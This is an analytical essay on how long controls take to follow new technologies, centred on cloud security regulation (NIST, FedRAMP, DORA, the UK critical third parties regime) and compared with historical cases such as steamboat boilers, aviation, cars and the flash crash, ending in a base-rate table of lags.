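Cloud customers share machines with strangers. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which is the standard definition, lists this sharing as an essential feature. A provider pools its equipment and assigns capacity to many customers as their needs change, which makes the service cheap. One company's records may sit on the same disk as a competitor's, separated only by software. Neither company can inspect that software, and a flaw in it could expose them both.

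Customers and providers also divide the work of security between them, and the division depends on what the customer rents.

| What the customer rents | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as storage and processing | Operating systems, applications and stored data | The underlying machines |
| A platform for running its own programs | Those programs and some settings | Operating systems and machines |
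| Finished software, such as email | A few settings | Nearly everything else |

A customer who rents cloud storage and leaves a folder of medical records open to the public causes a breach, even if the provider's equipment works correctly. The customer and provider may also each assume that the other is handling a safeguard, such as backups.

The third risk is concentration. When a bank ran its own data centre, a failure there mostly hurt that bank and its customers. If most banks rent from the same few providers, one failure can interrupt payments across a country. A careful bank can't solve this alone, because the provider it judges most reliable may be the one every other careful bank has chosen.

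Sharing machines was not entirely new when Amazon launched its S3 storage service in 2006, since companies and universities had bought time on shared computers in the 1960s. But concentration risk barely existed then, because almost no bank depended on Amazon's storage yet. If the lag in controlling that risk is counted from S3's launch, it includes years when there was little to control.

### Voluntary standards

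The first guidance came from the industry. The Cloud Security Alliance (2009), a newly formed coalition that later produced the CAIQ questionnaire, published *Security Guidance for Critical Areas of Focus in Cloud Computing* on 22 April 2009, 3.1 years after S3 opened.

Meanwhile, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, was defining "cloud computing". A definition doesn't restrict anyone, but buyers and auditors need one before they can write requirements. According to the document history for Mell and Grance, NIST published the final version on 28 September 2011. The lag was therefore 5.5 years.

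That figure overstates the wait. NIST put its fifteenth draft online in July 2009, and people used it as the standard definition until NIST published the final text, which was substantively the same. (NIST's announcement dates the start of work on the first draft to November 2009, four months after the fifteenth appeared, so the year is presumably a mistake.) A standard can thus be in use two years before its formal publication.

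The International Organization for Standardization was slower. Its standard for protecting personal data in public clouds, ISO/IEC 27018, came out in 2014. ISO/IEC 27017, which covers cloud security more generally and includes advice on dividing duties between provider and customer, followed in 2015. By then, cloud companies had for several years been able to offer SOC 2 reports and CAIQ answers as evidence of their security.

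### FedRAMP

A 2002 law required American federal agencies to secure their computer systems, including the cloud services they used. But agencies assessed these services separately, which caused the same duplication that had led banks to adopt a shared questionnaire. To address this, the federal chief information officer established the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) on 8 December 2011.

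Under the founding memorandum by VanRoekel (2011), in *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, approval worked as follows:

1. The provider adopts a standard set of safeguards, taken from a NIST catalogue, and documents them.
2. An accredited outside assessor audits the safeguards.
3. A board reviews the file and can grant a provisional authorization. Its members are the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.
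4. Any agency that wants the service can use the same file to decide whether to approve it.
5. The provider's security remains under monitoring after approval.

FedRAMP is stricter than SOC 2 in two ways. The government chooses the safeguards, whereas under SOC 2 a company's managers list their own, and officials review the assessor's work before anyone relies on it. But the memorandum legally bound only the agencies. A provider that didn't want federal customers could ignore it, and an agency running a private cloud for itself in its own building was exempt.

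Officials had spent 24 months preparing the programme before they issued the memorandum. In late 2010 they released a draft for public comment, FedRAMP's *Proposed Security Assessment and Authorization for Cloud Computing*. The memorandum then gave the programme 180 days to begin operating, and gave services that agencies were already using or buying another two years to comply. If the programme opened on schedule in June 2012, those services had until June 2014.

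The board's first authorization went to Autonomic Resources, a small company in North Carolina. GSA (2012) announced it on 27 December 2012, just over a year after the memorandum and 6.8 years after S3 opened. The agency estimated that reusing an assessment would save $200,000 each time.

Coverage then grew slowly. By December 2021, according to GSA (2021), FedRAMP had authorized 280 providers, or about 31 a year since the first authorization. More than 180 agencies were taking part, and they had reused authorized products over 3,000 times. That is more than ten reuses per provider, so the programme did reduce duplication. The figures don't show whether most of the agencies' cloud services had been through FedRAMP.

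President Biden signed the FedRAMP Authorization Act, the programme's first dedicated statute, on 23 December 2022 as part of a defence bill. *FedRAMP Codified* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the act's main aims as streamlining approvals and pushing agencies to rely on each other's approvals. Using this statute as the stop event gives a lag of 16.8 years, although the government had already been authorizing providers for ten of those years.

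The statute's provisions for the programme expire in December 2027, five years after enactment, unless Congress acts (FedRAMP, 2022). A control can also keep its name while most of its contents change. The White House budget office rescinded the 2011 memorandum in July 2024 and issued a replacement that, in the programme's own description, effectively created a new programme with the same name. In March 2025, the programme's managers announced a further redesign, FedRAMP 20x, meant to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks.

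### Dependence on a few providers

The EU's control on concentration risk is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. The European Commission proposed it in September 2020, and Parliament and the Council signed it in December 2022. It has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems and lets regulators supervise some of the firms' suppliers.

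The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities choose these suppliers together. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains the procedure. The authorities first collected data from the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts. They then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether firms used it for critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. A supplier provisionally judged critical could object before the authorities decided.

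The authorities published their first list of critical technology providers on 18 November 2025, ten months after DORA began to apply. It named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Supervisors will examine whether these companies manage risks properly. The list includes some EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how far European regulators can control the American cloud providers.

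Britain passed its law in 2023, a few months after the EU, but took longer than the EU to use it. The Bank of England had examined the subject by July 2021, in a report that HM Treasury (2024) cites as background to the regime. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 let the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The FCA's *Critical third parties* gives the later dates.

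| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The Act becomes law |
| 7 December 2023 | Regulators publish draft rules |
| 12 November 2024 | Regulators publish final rules |
| 1 January 2025 | The regime takes effect |
| 13 July 2026 | The first designations take effect |

The regime applied to no company for its first eighteen months, because its rules bind a company only once the Treasury has designated it. MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* noted that the first anniversary would pass without a designation, despite warnings from lawmakers. The date a rule takes effect can therefore be a poor stop event. For a regime that works by designation, a forecaster should also ask when the first company will be designated.

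A cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites it as showing how dependent the British financial sector had become on cloud services, and also mentions a parliamentary committee's January 2026 report on AI in financial services. Britain made its first designations nine months after the outage. The outage may have hurried the Treasury, but both the EU and Britain already had their laws when it happened. The EU published its list only a month after the outage, so the authorities must have done most of the assessment beforehand.

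The first four companies were the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The UK Government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, said regulators could gather information, assess the companies' resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. These powers cover only the services the financial system depends on, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

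On 17 November 2026, the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). This brought the total to nine. None of the five is primarily a cloud provider, so a regime that began with the cloud now covers other kinds of supplier. The government expects the total to stay small.

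DORA may spread in a similar way. Regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that it could eventually cover specialist AI developers as banks come to depend on them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) describes the same discussion. Because regulators could use the existing framework, most of the lag might be the time it takes for banks to become dependent on these developers and for regulators to notice.

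### How widespread cloud computing was when each control arrived

Official EU figures on cloud use begin in 2014, when 17.8 per cent of businesses paid for cloud services. Eurostat's *Cloud computing* puts the share at 45 per cent in 2023, and The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* puts it at 52.7 per cent in 2025. It probably passed half in about 2024. The table shows these figures alongside the lags. Shares for years between surveys are rough estimates that assume steady growth.

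| Control | Date | Years since S3 opened | EU businesses paying for cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance guidance | April 2009 | 3.1 | probably below 18% |
| Final NIST definition | September 2011 | 5.5 | probably below 18% |
| FedRAMP memorandum | December 2011 | 5.7 | probably below 18% |
| First FedRAMP authorization | December 2012 | 6.8 | probably below 18% |
| ISO/IEC 27018 | 2014 | about 8 | 18% |
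| ISO/IEC 27017 | 2015 | 9 to 10 | about 21% |
| FedRAMP Authorization Act | December 2022 | 16.8 | about 42% |
| DORA signed | December 2022 | 16.8 | about 42% |
| UK Act | June 2023 | 17.3 | 45% |
| DORA and UK regime in force | January 2025 | 18.8 | about half |
| First EU designations | November 2025 | 19.7 | 53% |
| First UK designations | July 2026 | 20.3 | probably above 53% |

The last column is only a rough guide to how established the technology was, because it covers European businesses and the programme was run by the American government. The figures also count a firm that rents only email the same as one that runs its whole business in the cloud. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) finds that hosting email is the most common use. Banks could have become dangerously dependent on a few providers well before half of all businesses had bought anything from them.

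The controls on shared machines and divided responsibility began early, when probably fewer than one in five businesses was exposed. Supervision of concentration risk began only after cloud use had become normal. Much of that difference comes from the choice of start date. The UK Act came just under two years after the Bank of England's July 2021 report, and the first designations came five years after it, which is no longer than many of the other lags in the table.

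### Whether controls followed adoption or caused it

A lag between first commercial use and first control seems to imply that people adopt a technology and institutions then react, and some cloud controls did follow this order. In the Cloud Security Alliance's founding announcement, eBay's chief information security officer, Dave Cullinane, said that security leaders should get involved early so that the "rapid adoption of cloud computing" would include good practices. DORA makes this order part of the law, because regulators choose suppliers for oversight partly by how much financial firms depend on them. No supplier could qualify until that dependence existed.

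Buyers who handle sensitive data may refuse to adopt a technology until a control exists. GSA's *Cloud computing security implications* (2011) argues that common security requirements would build trust between agencies and providers, and so speed up the move to secure cloud services. VanRoekel's memorandum also lists faster adoption among the programme's purposes. Both documents express the hopes of American officials promoting the programme, so they are weak evidence that it worked.

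At first, FedRAMP could authorize only cloud systems whose failure would do low or moderate harm. In 2016 it added requirements for high-impact data, and GSA said that this would allow more agencies to move to the cloud. For those agencies, the lack of requirements for high-impact data had been an obstacle. Comparing how quickly agencies moved high-impact and moderate-impact systems to the cloud before and after 2016 could show how large the effect was.

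Requiring approval can also delay adoption. GSA's *Cloud.gov becomes first fully open source FedRAMP solution* reports that cloud.gov, a government-built platform, took 23 weeks to be authorized under an accelerated process, which the agency presented as fast. The board's review took 15 of those weeks. The cloud.gov team spent the other eight making improvements, including better monitoring and staff training, so part of the delay was the control working as intended. Still, Congress was trying to speed up approvals in 2022, ten years after the first approval, which suggests that the process remained a bottleneck.

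Controls probably mattered less for ordinary companies. In 2025, 79.2 per cent of Finnish businesses paid for cloud services, but fewer than a quarter of Romanian ones did. Both countries were under the GDPR and had access to the same international standards, so differences in these controls can't explain the gap. The growth of cloud use also didn't change much over time, averaging about 3 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2023 and 3.7 points from 2023 to 2025. The nine-year average could hide a jump after a particular standard appeared, but a firm that only wants hosted email probably doesn't wait for a standard.

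If cautious buyers do wait, the early years of a lag do less harm than its length suggests, because the customers with the most to lose are not yet exposed. Their waiting also helps explain why some controls arrive quickly. A provider that can't sell to the government without an independent assessment has a commercial reason to help create one and pay for it. A bank and its provider have little reason to act on concentration risk, because both can be satisfied with an arrangement that endangers the whole financial system, so controls on that risk had to wait for legislators.

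## Fast, slow and missing controls in older technologies

Breach laws, supplier audits, data protection law and cloud supervision all concern records kept on computers, and most date from the past few decades. They may have developed at a different pace from controls on other technologies. Adding steamboats, electricity, aircraft, cars and stock exchanges makes the sample more varied, although these five cases are all American.

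| Technology | Start event | Stop event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | First commercially successful steamboat, 1807 | First federal safety act, July 1838 | 31 years |
| Electric power | Edison's first power station in New York, 1882 | Insurers' testing body, 1894 | 12 years |
| Aircraft | First powered flight, December 1903 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years |
| Cars | First pedestrian death, September 1899 | Federal vehicle safety act, September 1966 | 67 years |
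| Electronic share trading | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Trading halts for single shares, 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Nanotechnology | Debate over regulation, about 2006 | No dedicated safety statute by September 2021 | at least 15 years |
| Gene splicing | First modified bacteria, 1973 | None, since bills failed in 1977 and 1978 | no end date |

The start and stop events differ from row to row, and much of the spread comes from what each row counts as a control.

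### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly steamboat boiler explosion happened aboard the *Washington* in Ohio in 1816, nine years after Robert Fulton's first commercial steamboat (Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*). Most explosions happened at or near a dock. On early boats, the main drive shaft powered the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, so the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

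For decades, boatmen knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous but not why. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts how an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824 and led to a bill that failed in the House. Another explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, and a bill for compulsory inspections failed two years later. But the House asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to study the causes. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded.

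Uncertainty about the causes was only one obstacle. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper on the history of these laws, also lists opposition from steamboat owners and, most seriously, doubts about whether Congress had the power to interfere with private property in this way.

The Senate passed a bill in early 1838, at President Van Buren's urging. That April, the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The House then passed the bill, which became law on 7 July. As with California's breach law and the GDPR, the focusing event came when a bill was already in progress.

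The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months. It did not specify any test, so inspectors only had to give their opinion on whether the boilers were sound. Their only income from the work was the five dollars the owner paid each of them. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when not fraudulent. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence, which should have helped victims sue, but few did.

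The U.S. Congress passed a much stricter act on 30 August 1852. Inspectors now had to test high-pressure boilers every year by filling them with water at one and a half times the permitted working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Most of the act took effect on the main western rivers after four months and elsewhere after six. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspections, depending on the size of the boat, so Langlois and colleagues aren't quite right that the government now paid instead of the owners. The fees went to the government, which paid the inspectors a salary, and an inspector who took anything else from an owner lost the job.

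*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the new law to seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months. That figure looks too high, because Langlois and colleagues' rates imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. Most of the 700 would have had to die elsewhere or in other kinds of accident.

To estimate the effect of the two acts, Langlois and colleagues calculated annual explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew from 1825 to 1860. They ran a regression that allowed for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. The 1852 act coincided with a fall of about 65 per cent in the explosion rate, while the 1838 act had no detectable effect. As a check, they changed the date of the 1852 act to 1848 and 1850 in the analysis, and the effect disappeared.

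That is fairly good evidence that the 1852 act worked, although other improvements arrived at about the same time. Pumps that kept working while a boat was docked became widespread just before 1852. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents circulated 10,000 copies of a report on the causes of explosions, whereas the Franklin Institute's study had a print run of only 500. These changes probably account for some of the 65 per cent.

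Steamboats were also becoming safer without federal help. The explosion rate fell by nearly three-quarters between 1825 and 1837, before either act. The 31-year lag before the first binding rule is misleading both because the danger per mile was already falling and because the first rule that demonstrably worked took another 14 years.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation's 22-year lag starts from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, when there were no passenger airlines. The first scheduled passenger airline opened in Florida in January 1914, only 12 years before the Air Commerce Act. Britain was regulating flying by 1920, so immature technology does not fully explain the American delay.

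Much of the aviation industry wanted regulation, which was unusual. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs quotes Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover calling aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", but adds that this was not quite accurate. Several bills still failed. Manufacturers distrusted one another, the public suspected them of profiteering in the First World War, and defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover. Several congressional committees each controlled part of the subject and did not want to give up their part.

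In 1925, Congress began paying private companies to carry airmail, which drew large investors into the industry. That September, a Navy airship crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. President Coolidge preferred to wait for most problems to go away, but he now feared that Congress would pass something expensive, so he asked a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation. After hearing 99 witnesses, the board recommended a modest bureau in the Commerce Department, and its members introduced bills to create one. Coolidge signed the act on 20 May 1926, a little over eight months after the crash.

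The crash killed military crew on an airship, but the act mainly regulated civil aircraft and their pilots. Because the crash revealed little about the safety of civil flying, it seems to have sped up the law by making inaction politically risky.

According to the FAA, today's American aviation regulator, the new office issued its first regulations on 31 December 1926 and its first pilot's licence the following April. William MacCracken, the lawyer who ran the office, had drafted much of the House bill, which probably helped because he didn't have to work out what Congress had meant.

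The delay for cars was three times as long. On 13 September 1899, an electric taxi in Manhattan hit Henry Bliss, who died the next day. He is the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a car in the United States (Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian*). President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, almost 67 years after the collision.

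States had acted much sooner. Connecticut set a speed limit in 1901, and other states went on to register vehicles and license drivers. Federal control over how manufacturers built cars took 67 years. The state controls may have prolonged that wait. In a 1946 speech described by the Federal Highway Administration, President Truman recalled that as a senator he had failed to pass federal laws on registration and licensing because Congress was not ready to interfere with the states. State breach laws later had a similar effect on proposals for a federal breach law.

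Car crashes also kill people one or two at a time, so there was no single disaster like the *Moselle*. In *As Auto Safety Agency Turns 40, Challenges Remain*, Claybrook (2006) complains of decades of "dithering over conferences and studies", after which almost 50,000 people were dying each year. A scandal finally drew attention to the problem. In late 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, about dangerous car designs, and the next year General Motors admitted that it had hired detectives to investigate him.

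As with steamboats, travel was becoming safer before the federal law. Langlois and colleagues reproduce National Safety Council figures to compare with boilers.

| Period | Car deaths per million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 0.182 |
| 1943–47 | 0.105 |
| 1957 | 0.060 |
| 1967 | 0.055 |
| 1987 | 0.026 |

(Claybrook gives a rate of 5.5 per million miles for 1966, but must mean 5.5 per hundred million.) The rate roughly halved in the two decades before 1967 and again in the two decades after, so these figures alone show no obvious effect of the act on the pace. But progress had almost stopped between 1957 and 1967, and it might not have resumed without federal standards.

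### Electricity and the fire insurers

Thomas Edison's first central power station began supplying customers in lower Manhattan in 1882. Twelve years later, fire insurers backed a new testing body, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) explains that the insurers needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they had to pay when buildings burned.

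Insurers could act without persuading a legislature, which helps explain why this control arrived sooner than the statutes on boilers, aircraft and cars. They could also pressure customers to follow a voluntary standard by refusing cover or charging more for it. Weil notes that insurers similarly developed boiler inspection and made aircraft cover conditional on airworthiness and qualified pilots.

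Manufacturers now pay for the laboratory's tests, which gives it the same conflict of interest as auditors of software suppliers. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because buyers are usually the people an unsafe product would hurt, so they want a safety mark they can trust. In its early decades, the laboratory had a stronger reason to be careful because it answered to insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes.

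Weil tells this history to support compulsory insurance for AI developers and gives no figures on electrical fires, so it is better evidence of why insurers acted than of how much they achieved. Their motive also depended on fires being frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. As Weil acknowledges, insurers have less reason to investigate a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt them whatever they had charged.

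### Trading halts after the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. A few securities briefly traded for a penny. On 10 June, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) approved rules to prevent such swings in individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The exchanges could begin using the rules the next day.

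The Commission already had the power to approve exchange rules under a 1934 statute. It also had little to design, because the exchanges drafted the rules and two similar mechanisms already existed. One stopped trading across the whole market if the Dow Jones share index fell by 10 per cent. It had not operated on 6 May because the index fell by at most 9.16 per cent, according to a source quoted in *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*.

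The other mechanism, a short trading pause, had just been used. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes how the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading in its main share-index contract for five seconds that afternoon, after which the price rebounded. Regulators therefore had recent evidence that a short pause could help, although a single rebound doesn't prove that the pause caused it.

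The first rules were the fastest control in the sample, but they were narrow. They covered only shares in the S&P 500 index, for a six-month trial, and did not operate near the start or end of the trading day. They also excluded exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share. These funds made up about 70 per cent of the securities whose trades exchanges cancelled because prices had fallen so far.

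| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2010 | Halts for S&P 500 shares | 5 weeks |
| 10 September 2010 | Extension to about 1,000 large companies and some funds | 4 months |
| 5 April 2011 | Exchanges propose a fuller replacement | 11 months |
| May 2012 | Commission approves it as a trial | 2 years |
| 8 April 2013 | Replacement begins operating | 2.9 years |
| April 2019 | Replacement becomes permanent | 8.9 years |

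The SEC (2010) announced the September extension, and its *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) gives the later dates. The replacement prevents trades outside a moving band of prices, rather than stopping the market after a bad trade. On a turbulent morning in August 2015, shares reopened at inaccurate prices and promptly paused again. The exchanges corrected the reopening procedure in November 2017.

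According to the 2019 order, the Commission's economists found evidence that the replacement reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the first halts. Another analysis found that the replacement increased the number of pauses and cancelled trades in one class of securities, but the data predated an important correction to the reference prices. Because the Commission let the trial run for six years, it got better evidence about its control than most regulators have about theirs.

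The five-week figure also depends on counting from the crash. The 2013 notes date the start of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, to 1998. If that practice is the risk, the lag to the first halts was 12 years. Someone who takes this view could also reasonably object that the halts limit the damage from fast trading without restricting the trading itself.

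### Controls that never came

Nanotechnology makes materials with structures a few billionths of a metre across, which can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In about 2006, Marchant took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, Marchant wrote that the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

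In January 2017, the Environmental Protection Agency used its existing powers over chemicals to require companies to report once on certain nanoscale materials. This was a weak disclosure rule, and nanotechnology still had no dedicated safety statute. If the lag is measured until such a statute passes, nanotechnology is a censored case, with a lag of at least 15 years and no end yet observed.

In 1973, scientists first used gene splicing to put foreign genes into bacteria that could copy them, and some worried that a modified bacterium would escape and start an epidemic. Leading researchers called for a pause on certain experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to discuss precautions. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for the work it paid for. Congress debated bills to cover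 everyone else in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The epidemic never came, and the agency gradually relaxed its guidelines.

The first control on gene splicing therefore took three years and came before any harm, but Congress never passed the statute. It is hard to say whether Congress failed, because there may have been no epidemic either because the danger was smaller than scientists feared or because the guidelines prevented an accident.

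Histories of regulation mostly start from a law and work backwards, so they omit cases that produced no law, including both the failed bills on gene splicing and the electric can opener. This selection bias matters because nobody knows in advance whether a new technology will lead to a law. In 1977, someone who had studied only cases that ended in a law would have tried to predict when Congress would regulate gene splicing, without asking whether it would.

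### What changes the speed

Existing legal authority is one of the factors with the clearest evidence of speeding up regulation, but it is not enough on its own. The Commission already had authority and took five weeks to introduce trading halts, whereas Congress took decades to establish federal authority over boilers. Yet the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has been slow, even though it has had the power to set workplace safety standards since its creation in the early 1970s. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 standards that the agency had issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The auditors blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and courts that demanded a high standard of evidence.

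That agency is probably an extreme case. In a 2010 study of federal rulemaking, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that procedural requirements did not generally prevent agencies from acting in good time. Their sample included many routine rules, though, and a new control on a powerful industry may have more in common with a workplace standard. A regulator that already has legal authority does not have to wait for a statute, but the time it then takes to act varies enormously.

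A visible disaster also helps, particularly if someone already has a proposal. Political scientist Thomas Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* compares how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected attention in Congress. Earthquakes prompted more discussion of preventing damage than hurricanes did. Birkland argues that this was because earthquakes had an organized community of scientists and engineers who could tell Congress what to do, while hurricanes had no comparable group, so hearings after them concentrated on relief.

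Congress had debated bills on liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill, which looks like a quick response, but much of the work was more than a decade old. Birkland's study is limited because it measures attention more directly than speed. Committees can hold hearings for years without passing anything, as the record on car safety shows.

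Studies of how laws spread between states provide the best evidence for the value of a ready template. Jack Walker's 1969 study, which Romanosky and colleagues use to explain the spread of breach laws, measured how long earlier policies took to spread. Policies that states began adopting in the late nineteenth century took about 52 years to reach their last adopter, compared with 26 years for those that began after 1930. Part of that fall is because Walker's data ended in 1966, so a policy that began in 1930 could not show a spread of more than 36 years. The time to reach the first twenty states fell less, from 23 years to 18. Breach laws reached twenty states in about three years, after ChoicePoint's disclosure had made the subject prominent.

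In a 2009 study of several dozen state policies, Sean Nicholson-Crotty found that laws spread fastest when the public cared about the subject and the policy was technically simple. Breach notification laws fit both conditions. A rule that requires expert judgement about whether a complex machine is safe is less simple, even if a neighbouring state has already written one.

The evidence on organized buyers and insurers comes from individual histories. Fire insurers created an electrical testing body within 12 years, and banks and other large customers produced standard security questionnaires without waiting for a general law. In both cases, the people demanding the control stood to lose money and could withhold something the supplier needed. These are plausible causes of the controls, but nobody seems to have compared many technologies with and without such buyers or insurers.

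Opposition is similarly hard to measure, partly because opponents can change their minds about the details. Steamboat owners resisted the early boiler bills, and eastern owners were still resisting in 1852. Western owners, however, wanted a different inspection system and supported government licensing of engineers, perhaps because it would spare them the cost of finding and training competent ones. Their support probably made the stricter act easier to pass, but they also got Congress to drop the rule that protected passengers by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence.

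## Combining the cases into a base rate

Reference class forecasting is a standard procedure for turning past cases into a prediction. It grew out of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 work on why people underestimate how long their plans will take. As Flyvbjerg (2006) describes it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The set has to be large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough that the projects are comparable.

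Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had not used this knowledge in his own estimate because he had thought only about the project in front of him. Kahneman calls this the inside view, and he calls looking at comparable cases the outside view.

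The outside view is harder to apply to controls on technology because there are fewer past cases. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had several hundred transport forecasts, while the histories of breach laws, supplier audits, data protection, the cloud and older technologies provide about a dozen usable cases. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Still, officials fall behind schedule much as builders do. For example, the US agency writing the incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure missed its October 2025 deadline.

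### Twelve cases in one table

The lags below are in years from first commercial use or, if that has no date, from the nearest dated event. A binding rule counts only if it bound private firms or individuals. That excludes Hesse's 1970 Act and FedRAMP, which bound only public bodies. A question mark means the figure depends on a doubtful date or a debatable choice. A plus sign means the control had not arrived after that many years, and "by" means it had arrived no later than that.

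| Risk category | Start event | First voluntary standard | First binding rule in force | Majority coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | First commercial steamboat, 1807 | no date | 31 | 31 |
| Electrical fires, US | Edison's power station, 1882 | 12 | no date | no date |
| Car collisions, US | First pedestrian death, 1899 | no date | 2? | by 67 |
| Air crashes, US | First passenger airline, 1914 | no date | 13 | 13 |
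| Insecure suppliers, US | Payroll bureaus, early 1960s | 36? | 60+ | by 58? |
| Misuse of personal data, Europe | Computer databases, about 1964 | 16? | 9? | by 54? |
| Stolen records, US | Computer databases, about 1964 | no date | 39? | 42? |
| Computer intrusion, US | Blue boxes on sale, 1971 | no date | 13? | 15? |
| Gene splicing, US | First modified bacteria, 1973 | 3? | 5+ | 5+ |
| High-speed share trading, US | First use, about 1998 | no date | 12? | 12? |
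| Cloud computing, US and EU | Amazon's S3, 2006 | 3 | 19? | 19? |
| Nanotechnology, US | Debate over regulation, about 2006 | no date | 11? | no date |

Most of the question marks come from choices that someone else could reasonably make differently. The supplier row uses SysTrust as the first suitable standard, and using SOC 2 instead would change 36 years to about 50. The intrusion row starts with a device for stealing telephone calls. It uses the narrow 1984 computer crime law as the first rule, but the broader 1986 Act for coverage. The cloud row mixes two risks, because the 2009 industry guidance dealt with general security while the EU's DORA deals largely with banks' dependence on a few providers. The gene splicing guidelines were voluntary except for researchers with federal money. The nanotechnology rule only required companies to report once.

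Coverage in the last column means legal coverage. On paper, a national law covers everyone from its first day, even if inspectors are careless, as steamboat boiler inspectors were after 1838. The GDPR covered personal data throughout the EU by 2018. Most countries had some data protection law by then too, since the consulting firm Deloitte reported that year that nearly 30 per cent had none.

| Stop event | Cases with a definite lag | Median | Range |
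|---|---|---|---|
| First voluntary standard | 5 | 12 years | 3 to 36 |
| First binding rule in force | 9 | 13 years | 2 to 39 |
| Majority coverage | 6 | 17 years | 12 to 42 |

The medians for voluntary standards and binding rules come from mostly different rows, so the one-year gap between them doesn't show how long a binding rule takes to follow a voluntary standard. Comparing within rows is safer. Four cases have a dated voluntary standard and a known position on binding rules. The voluntary standard came first in three of them (the cloud, suppliers and gene splicing), and the binding rule came first for European personal data. So weaker controls tend to arrive sooner, though four cases are little evidence.

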